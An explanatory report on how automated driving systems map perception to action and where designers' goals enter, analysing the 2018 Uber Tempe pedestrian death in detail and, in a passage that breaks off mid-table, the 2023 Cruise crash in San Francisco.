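# Designer intent and learned perception in self-driving cars

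## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into action, and where its designers' goals enter

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, in the conditions their developers designed them for. Cars with an ADS already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims its fleet has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Tesla sells a system that drives a whole city trip while a person at the wheel watches and stands ready to take over. It is not strictly an ADS because it needs that person, though much of its software does the same work.

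Developers want a self-driving car to, for example, stop for a school bus, give way to someone on a crossing and keep to the speed limit. Designer intent is the behaviour they meant the car to show, as expressed in their rules, priorities, training targets and stated safety goals. The car's software has only sensor readings to work from, and it uses them to estimate what is around the car many times a second. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out, produce much of that estimate. The car's behaviour may therefore differ from what its designers intended either because the estimate is wrong or because the instructions for acting on it are wrong.

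### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 30 mph and a woman is standing at the kerb. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for handling this situation as a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs, each passing its result to the next.

The car first senses its surroundings. According to Waymo, cameras record colour and can read signs, lidar (laser ranging) measures shape in three dimensions, and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. At this point the woman appears in the data as a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser points. The software also locates the car on a stored map, which already includes the crossing.

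Perception turns the readings into objects. A neural network puts a three-dimensional box around the cluster and labels it, here as "pedestrian", with a confidence score. Developers nearly always use a learned component for this step. A tracker then links the box to boxes from earlier moments, so the system can follow the woman as one object and estimate her speed. Trackers often use hand-coded formulas. One example is the Kalman filter, which combines an object's predicted position with the position the sensors measured. All but two of the entries that *nuScenes* (2020) lists from a 2019 contest on nuScenes, a public research dataset of driving scenes, used this filter.

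Prediction estimates where she will go over the next few seconds, using both neural networks and assumptions written by developers. The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019), from Uber's self-driving unit, divides planning into a high-level decision (keep the lane, change lanes, yield) and a smooth path for the next five to ten seconds. Engineers have traditionally coded the planning stage by hand. Last, control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking, usually by formula. These divisions are not strict, and any stage can mix learned and coded parts.

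### Who counts as a pedestrian, and what pedestrians do

A network can only label objects with classes from a list that people wrote. The nuScenes dataset started with 23 classes of labelled object. For its detection task, its makers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers, ambulances and police vehicles became "void", which the task ignores. A network trained on those ten classes cannot identify the person in the road as a police officer directing traffic. In Waymo's public dataset, people draw boxes around only four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, though a subset of the camera images has labels for 28 finer classes. These are research datasets. A commercial fleet will have its own list, also written by people and probably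 longer.

Designers' intent also enters, less visibly, through labels. Human annotators follow written definitions to label the examples from which the network learns. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, has a separate class for electric scooters and hoverboards, and counts electric bicycles as bicycles. Annotators need a further rule for someone walking a bicycle, and whatever they decide becomes the correct answer in the network's training.

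The number of examples matters as much as how they are defined. When the nuScenes team trained PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, it scored 68.4 out of 100 on cars and 59.7 on pedestrians, the two most common classes. It scored only 4.1 on construction vehicles, which are rare in the data and vary greatly in shape. These scores show how unevenly a single detector can perform on classes that appear equal in a list, but they come from a 2020 baseline and don't indicate how well a present-day robotaxi would perform.

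The car's next action depends on the class. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a coded module for crossings. The module's documentation, *Crosswalk*, lists four true-or-false switches that set whether it looks and stops for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, and objects of unknown class. If perception classifies the woman as "unknown", the last switch determines whether this module yields to her or ignores her.

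Developers also write rules for how each class behaves. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* documents an older version of the prediction software, which predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the road. It predicts that a person will move in a straight line at constant speed, except around a crossing. If a person moves towards the crossing or stops near it, the software assumes they intend to cross and adds a path to the far side. It adds such a path for the woman in the example. If she were standing fifty metres further along the kerb, with no crossing within reach, it would in effect predict that she would stay still.

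Learned predictors replace such assumptions with patterns from recorded traffic, but a road user's class can still matter. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) investigate whether the parts of a prediction network should differ for each class.

### The planner as a formula

Most coded planners, and many partly learned ones, solve some version of this problem:

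τ* = arg min over τ of Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(τ, Ŝ), subject to gⱼ(τ, Ŝ) ≤ 0 for every j

Here τ is a candidate path together with its speeds, and τ* is the one the car will follow. Each cᵢ is a cost, for example for passing close to an obstacle, braking harshly or straying from the lane centre. Each weight wᵢ sets how much that cost counts. Each gⱼ is a constraint the path must satisfy. Ŝ is the estimated state of the world, which the formula uses instead of the true state. It consists of the map and the objects with their classes, positions, speeds and predicted paths.

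Published planners use different costs. The planner in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), a paper on the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, adds up costs for smoothness, obstacles and departure from an ideal line. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) notes that engineers can encode speed limits and other traffic rules as hard constraints. Sadat and colleagues' planner discards any path the car could not physically drive, then scores the rest on a longer list of costs.

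One item on that list covers the woman at the kerb. When the software predicts a pedestrian close to the edge of the car's lane, or crossing it, the planner places a virtual stopping point at a safe distance before her. A path that overshoots this point incurs a penalty, the square of the overshoot multiplied by the probability of the prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that driving on would overshoot by 3 metres, that stopping would forfeit progress worth 4 units, and that both weights are 1. The penalty for driving on is 9p, where p is the probability that she steps out, and the penalty for stopping is 4. The car stops if p is above 4/9, about 44%. If the prediction software puts p at 0.3, the car follows the formula and drives past her.

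A real team would raise the weight on yielding until that answer changed, and much of the designers' intent enters a planner this way. Sadat and colleagues report that engineers set most costs by hand and spend much of their development time re-tuning them whenever another part of the system changes. They instead learned the weights from recorded human driving. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) combines the two approaches. Its designers fixed the weights for safety and traffic-light violations at 10, because they regarded these as constraints, and learned the others from data. The learned weights led to fewer failures in simulated driving than hand-tuned ones did.

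In a weighted sum of goals, a large enough gain in comfort or progress can always outweigh a small increase in danger. Ranking the goals avoids this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score of zero or more. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds above 45 km/h, and a harm rule might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Where the rules form a single ranking, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule first and uses a lower one only to break a tie. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle when the other lane is clear.

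In a harder example from the same paper, an oncoming vehicle now occupies the other lane, so both paths end in a crash. If the designers rank collisions that are their car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking is a moral and legal choice, written down where a regulator could in principle read it.

Censi and colleagues also let the car learn some values from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They argue that this can never compromise safety as long as the safety rules keep the highest priority. The argument holds for the outcomes that the planner compares, but those outcomes include the future movements of everyone else on the road, which the planner can only predict.

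Every coded rule therefore depends on the car's current estimate of its surroundings. For example, "stop for pedestrians" becomes "stop when the predicted path of an object classified as a pedestrian meets the car's path".

Autoware's crossing module compares the time the car needs to reach the possible collision point with the time the pedestrian needs. In the documentation's worked example, the car may go first if its own time plus a margin of 4 seconds is less than the pedestrian's. Suppose the car is 3 seconds away, and the woman is now walking and has 6.5 metres to go. At 1.3 metres per second, the average for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, she will arrive in 5 seconds. Since 3 + 4 is more than 5, the car should stop. But if the tracker underestimates her speed at 0.8 metres per second, her computed time becomes about 8 seconds, and the car carries on because 7 is less than 8. The rule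 contains no mistake, but the wrong speed estimate lets the car pass 2 seconds ahead of her, half the margin the developers asked for.

Designers can write rules that account for uncertainty in the car's perception. *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2022) presents one planner for confident estimates, which keeps a fixed distance from other vehicles, and another for uncertain estimates, which penalises the probability of a collision. Autoware's module yields when a pedestrian signal's colour is unknown, as it does when the signal is green. These rules help only when the software flags an estimate as uncertain, so they don't protect against a wrong estimate made with high confidence.

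### False alarms and misses

At some point in the chain, a threshold turns a score into an action. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever the estimated probability of an imminent collision exceeds a set value. The invented figures below cover a million miles that include 100 real emergencies. The loose threshold is the lower one, so the car brakes more readily.

| Threshold | False stops | Misses | Emergencies met | Share of hard stops with a real cause |
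|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 9% |
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The loose setting misses fewer emergencies, but it also causes a needless emergency stop every thousand miles, and each one risks a rear-end collision. Moving from loose to strict prevents 990 false stops and adds 9 misses, or 110 fewer false stops for each added miss. The strict setting is better only if a miss does less harm than 110 false stops. In general, if a miss is k times as harmful as a false stop, braking does less expected harm whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds 1/(k + 1). Data can help to estimate the harms, but somebody has to decide how to weigh an injured pedestrian against a hundred jolted passengers. Unlike a change in the threshold, a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once.

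Real software contains many such settings. Perception software sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which makes the car brake suddenly at an empty crossing. Autoware therefore has an option to ignore stationary objects that newly appear around a crossing with traffic lights. This prevents braking for false detections, but presumably also makes the car ignore the occasional real pedestrian who has just come into view. Another setting lets the car drive on when someone stands at the kerb without crossing, after a wait that depends on their distance from the crossing. The sample values in Autoware's *behavior velocity crosswalk module* are 3 seconds for someone 1 metre away and none for someone 5 metres away. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off with "action suppression", a feature that was meant to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres and was active in the fatal Tempe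 crash of 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

### End-to-end models

The modular design lets engineers test and replace one part at a time and, after a failure, check what each stage produced. Its critics object that nobody can write a rule for every rare situation, and that the parts may serve conflicting goals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning.

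End-to-end training addresses the second objection by adjusting all parts of the system together. An end-to-end model is one network, or a chain of networks, that maps sensor data to a driving path or to steering and acceleration commands. Training uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every layer, back to the raw input. The network can then form whatever internal description of the street suits the driving task, even one that contains nothing corresponding to "pedestrian".

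The same survey criticizes the term for covering rather different machines. Some models go directly from image to action. Others also learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks, which makes them easier to interpret and more robust, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). But if the side task marks the woman at the kerb, engineers still don't know whether the chosen path depended on her, only that the network could detect her.

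Waymo's current design sits between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network turns camera, lidar and radar data into both recognisable objects and learned numerical codes, a second network interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Training signals pass through all three parts. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path, and Waymo later said that it checks against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer AI-based, so the check does not rely only on written rules. The company argues that a pure end-to-end system is a black box, a claim that also helps it promote its own product over its rivals'. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Waymo's network for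 interpreting unusual scenes closely resembles what Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe.

In an end-to-end model, which has no line of code for yielding, developers express their intent through the human driving they select for the model to imitate and the rewards and penalties they attach to its behaviour in simulation. Waymo trains its driver with such rewards and penalties, helped by a separate model, the Critic, which it has tuned to detect unsafe driving, traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. The rewards play the same role as the weights in the planner formula, but while an engineer can read a weight directly, finding out how a reward has affected the network requires testing.

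### Where the car may drive

Under either design, the developers also choose the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that when Waymo opened in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, it began inside a fixed geographic boundary and widened the area as results came in. This is perhaps the crudest control designers have, since they can keep the cars off snowy roads if the detector is poor in snow.

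Even this limit depends partly on the estimate. A car can compare its position with a boundary on a map quite reliably, but it can apply a rule such as "no heavy fog" only to fog that its software has detected or that someone has reported to it. The domain also has to match the training data. On the night scenes in nuScenes, the 2020 lidar detector scored 36% lower than it did overall, and two camera-based detectors scored 55% and 58% lower. The team cautions that night scenes contain few objects and are hard to label. Still, a company that had approved night driving based on the overall score would have overestimated how well its system detected objects at night.

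### Five kinds of failure

When a car does something its developers did not want, or should not have wanted, it helps to know which part of this process went wrong. Most cases fall into five kinds of failure.

- Wrong input: a sound rule acts on a mistaken perception or prediction. The car stops for people, but the software takes a man standing behind a postbox for part of the postbox.
- Missing case: the designers provided no suitable behaviour for the situation. Sheep fill the lane, and the software has no procedure for animals that will not move.
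- Weak response: the software recognises the hazard, but the prescribed reaction is inadequate. It detects ice and takes 5 mph off the speed where the car ought to crawl.
- Rule conflict: two intended behaviours compete and the wrong one wins. An ambulance needs room, but the rule against crossing a solid line outranks the rule about making way.
- Wrong intent: the car does what its designers chose, and the choice was unsafe or unlawful. They let it exceed the speed limit by 10 mph to keep up with traffic, and it does.

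These categories are specific to this report and are not an industry standard. One event can fall into several of them. For example, a tracker may lose a pedestrian, and the emergency stop that follows when it finds her again may be too gentle. The distinctions matter because the repairs differ. More training examples may fix a wrong input but won't fix a bad priority. The categories are easiest to tell apart in a modular car, where investigators can check the log for the perception stage's output and the rule that fired. In a pure end-to-end model, an investigator may see only that the car failed to stop. It can be very hard to establish whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or had learned to drive past people like her.

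## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian classified as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. This was probably the first time a self-driving vehicle had killed a pedestrian (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, with a speed limit of 45 mph, and the nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet further on. These conditions fell within the operational design domain Uber had chosen for its Tempe tests, which allowed night driving and speeds of up to 45 mph.

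The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber and examined the output of each sensor. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software classified Herzberg at each moment, where it predicted she would go and what it did in response. Few crashes of self-driving cars have such a detailed public record.

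### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, the positions where it had already been detected. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | System action |
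|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Treats her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Drops history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Uses new history and lane goal |
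| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | Drops history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | Drops history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Uses new history and lane goal |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her, to the right |
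| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Finds steering plan no longer possible; begins action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Ends suppression; sounds alert; plans gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency, but only for a right turn it had planned at the next junction.

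The radar detected the pedestrian early enough, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the software tracked an object at her position until the crash. She was walking from the central median towards the car's lane, from the car's left to its right. But until 1.2 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her had her either standing still or travelling in the same direction as the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

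### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

The unstable classification was a perception error, presumably by a learned component. Someone walking a bicycle is hard to fit into any list of classes. The error became dangerous because of how engineers had programmed the software to respond to each class.

When the class of an object changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It couldn't measure movement without earlier positions, so each time Herzberg's label changed, it in effect treated her as stationary. It then needed at least one more observation under the same label before it could predict any movement. The label changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

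Uber's software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class. According to the NTSB, the software treated their current position as static and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Assuming that an object will stay still is reasonable for a cardboard box, but not for something crossing the road. The first "other" label lasted one second, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, which should have been long enough to measure a walking pace from the lidar data.

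IEEE Spectrum's account of the crash stresses the tracking history that was lost when Herzberg's label changed, but the goals the software assigned to each type of object mattered at least as much. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had about a second of unbroken history, during which Herzberg probably moved more than a metre sideways. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, apparently because the assumption that bicycles follow lanes outweighed the evidence that this one was crossing them.

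In this report's terms, the planner had a sound rule but received a wrong input. The rule was to change course or slow down when an object's predicted path crossed the car's. The prediction software had a missing case, because it had no suitable behaviour for an object whose movement was clear but whose class was uncertain.

### Could the software recognise pedestrians away from a crossing?

Many accounts of the crash claim that the software could label something a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk. *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* (McCausland, 2019) attributes this claim to an unnamed NTSB document, and IEEE Spectrum also makes it. Fortune (2019) makes the weaker claim that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

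The claim therefore has some basis in the documents that the NTSB released two weeks before it adopted its final report, but the final report does not repeat the claim. In the final report, the NTSB wrote that the software "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no explicit goal. The software might still predict a midblock path (one between junctions) from their observed speed and direction, provided it continually detected and classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the same provision. This provision would have been pointless if the software could never classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian.

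In one sentence of its final report, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Read literally, this makes her location a reason for both the wrong label and the wrong path. But in its later analysis the NTSB separates the two, attributing the failure to classify her to the general difficulty of identifying objects and listing the missing jaywalking goal as a further reason for the wrong path. This seems the better reading because it agrees with the NTSB's detailed description of how prediction worked.

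If the popular account were right, a rule about location would have prevented the software from labelling her a pedestrian, and deleting that rule might have been enough. According to the NTSB's fuller account, the software could have labelled her correctly but didn't. The rule about goals for pedestrians never applied because the software never classified her as one.

Uber knew that people crossed roads midblock. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out in a concurring statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between junctions, away from crossings. Uber had prepared its operators for jaywalkers but had not designed its software to account for them.

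### Action suppression and the limits on braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision and a different set of coded rules applied. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Police tests at the site found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, a car that starts with its brakes off needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

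On detecting an emergency, the software followed a fixed sequence:

1. It held back braking for one second. During this time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the hazard remained, it calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

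Uber called the first step "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms. This is the tradeoff between false alarms and misses from the previous section, except that here the person in the driver's seat was responsible for handling a miss.

The sequence had a serious weakness because it left the human driver to avoid a collision in the cases where braking mattered most. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. If the hazard was real and stayed put, a second's delay at speed brought the car closer and required even harder braking. The software could therefore reach the braking branch of step 3 only if the danger had partly cleared or the first estimate had been wrong.

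The operator received no alert when the software began its one-second suppression of braking. IEEE Spectrum reports that she did, but according to the NTSB, the alert sounded at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact. She would have had to notice the danger herself, without knowing that the software had detected an emergency and was holding back the brakes.

The NTSB gave a simpler account of these rules in its preliminary report, which Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises. It said that the software determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. It also quoted Uber as saying that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The final report shows that the car could brake hard, but only after the delay and only if this would prevent the crash altogether.

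The decision not to brake merely to soften an impact is the hardest of these choices to defend, because a collision at 25 mph is much less likely to kill a pedestrian than one at 39 mph. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that combining it with the decision not to brake to reduce the impact made the system less safe. The car did what its designers had specified, so this part of the crash came from a weak response and arguably from wrong intent too.

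### The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with a factory-installed collision-warning and automatic emergency braking system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber left it active when a human drove the car but deactivated it whenever the ADS took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. The radars in the two systems used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between the systems if both commanded braking at once. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help in the nine months between the crash and the resumption of testing. It moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system would have priority.

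Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have handled the crash, assuming that the driver did nothing. It tested 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car avoided her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

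The simulation also assumed ideal sensors that detected Herzberg at 50 metres, as soon as she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, so this assumption removes much of the difficulty. City Safety's published limits are another reason for caution. The NTSB states that the system worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The Uber car was travelling at just over 43 mph when braking would have begun, so a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 15 mph, not under 10.

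Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, another 2017 Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds of up to 37 mph. The evidence suggests that the disabled system would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, though 17 out of 20 is not a measured success rate.

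### The operator and the official cause

Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Video from inside the car shows that while it was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it.

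The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

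This ordering puts a human error first and the software's design some way behind it. The NTSB had good evidence that the operator's inattention mattered. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the same report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and they do worse as the automation improves. Uber's emergency procedure depended on that ability. In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, which it said allowed it to run more test vehicles, and its managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars. The operator broke Uber's rules by being distracted, but Uber should have expected this to happen.

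The NTSB does not assign fault, so neither its findings nor the choice of official cause settles who was legally to blame. To explain how designers' goals turn into behaviour, it is best to treat the operator as part of the design. Uber intended the car to avoid pedestrians, and it relied on her to do this at midblock crossings and in emergencies.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with changes to its software and operating rules. When an object's class changed, the software now kept the object's earlier positions and used them with the class to predict a path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and braking systems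 stayed on while the ADS drove. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to see what difference its technical changes would have made. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the collision. Uber was testing its own software on a case its engineers had studied closely. The NTSB notes that the new version also included changes it does not list, so the result can't show which changes mattered.

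Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. If so, the delay may never have been necessary. However, Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car can stop in a far shorter distance and has more time to confirm a hazard before braking, so the result doesn't show how often the software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph on the Tempe route.

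In August 2020 Uber updated its voluntary safety report and promised to publish more safety information, as Laing reports.

### Which single change would have given the car time to brake?

The recorded speeds allow a rough answer. Suppose that Uber's limits stay as they were, at a = 7 m/s² for braking and j = 5 m/s³ for jerk. A car travelling at v = 19.9 m/s (44.6 mph) first spends t = a/j = 1.4 seconds building up to full permitted braking, and then holds it until it stops. The distance it needs is

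d = v·t − j·t³/6 + (v − j·t²/2)² / 2a ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 metres

About 2.2 seconds before impact, the car was 42 metres away. If it had correctly predicted Herzberg's path by then, it could have stopped within its normal limits, with no emergency and no suppression. By 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late, as only about 22 metres remained.

Adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would probably have changed nothing in this crash by itself. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so it would never have given her that goal. Press accounts emphasised the missing goal more than any other omission.

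Keeping her tracking history is a better candidate. By 2.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for three seconds, and the stored positions would have shown steady movement across the road. But the old software ignored about a second of sideways movement while it classified her as a bicycle in a lane, and it treated every "other" object as static. Three seconds of history might have outweighed the lane goal, but the record does not show that it would have. A stable but wrong label would not have been enough either, since an object permanently labeled "bicycle" would have kept its lane goal.

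The change to perception most likely to have worked is a correct and lasting "pedestrian" label, in place at least 2.2 seconds before impact and preferably a second or so earlier. The old rules could then have predicted from her observed movement that she would cross, though the NTSB says only that the software "might" have done so.

A stronger fix to the prediction rules would have been to project every object's measured movement forward, whatever its class, and brake if the projected path crossed the car's. For any object with a clear direction of travel, this would have replaced the lane goal and the static assumption and avoided the loss of history. The approach resembles obstacle detection without classes, which researchers have since tested on unfamiliar objects. It would also have caused some false alarms, for example when a cyclist briefly swerved towards the car's lane.

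No single change to the emergency rules would have had a comparable effect. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the software would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the collision, and would have sounded the alert and slowed the car gently. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed emergency braking to lessen an unavoidable collision, the brakes would have come on 0.2 seconds before impact. The estimates below are for changing the rules together. They start from the car's recorded speed 1.2 seconds before impact and assume that the brakes respond instantly and that Herzberg does not get clear of the car.

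| Emergency rules at 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| As in the crash | 39 mph (recorded) |
| No delay, braking for mitigation, original limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, with Uber's later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |
| Immediate braking at the car's full 0.92 g | Stops 1 to 2 metres short |

The last row is optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. A lag of 0.2 seconds would turn the near miss into an impact at about 14 mph. Still, the row suggests that the NTSB's timing for an attentive driver was cautious. The agency appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time available. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed in that time, so full braking could have begun as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact.

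Even when the software recognised the danger, therefore, the car was still physically able to avoid killing Herzberg or at least to hit her far more slowly. For it to do so, Uber would have had to abandon the delay, the ban on mitigation braking and both of its limits. Leaving Volvo's system switched on would have achieved much the same result without changing Uber's classifier or rules, and it is the single change with the best evidence behind it.

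## Cruise's San Francisco crash, 2023: a rule for pulling over after a collision that dragged a pedestrian

The Uber car in Tempe braked too late partly because coded rules held back its response. Five years later in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. Another coded rule then made it pull over, dragging her underneath.

The car belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, and had nobody inside. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, it was crossing Market Street beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman on the far crosswalk and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped for a twentieth of a second and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

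Cruise commissioned a technical analysis of the crash from the engineering consultancy Exponent and a report on its own conduct afterwards from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and published both in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). It blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis, including several tables in the section on its collision rules. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a more critical account by a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merges the two reports into a single timeline.

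| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman steps onto the far crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will cross the lane; keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the lane and enters the Nissan's | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | 15 | She pauses, blocked by oncoming traffic | Moves slightly to the right within its lane |
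| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | None |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | Nissan carries her along | Loses steady track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | None |
| −0.41 | – | – | Predicts an imminent collision |
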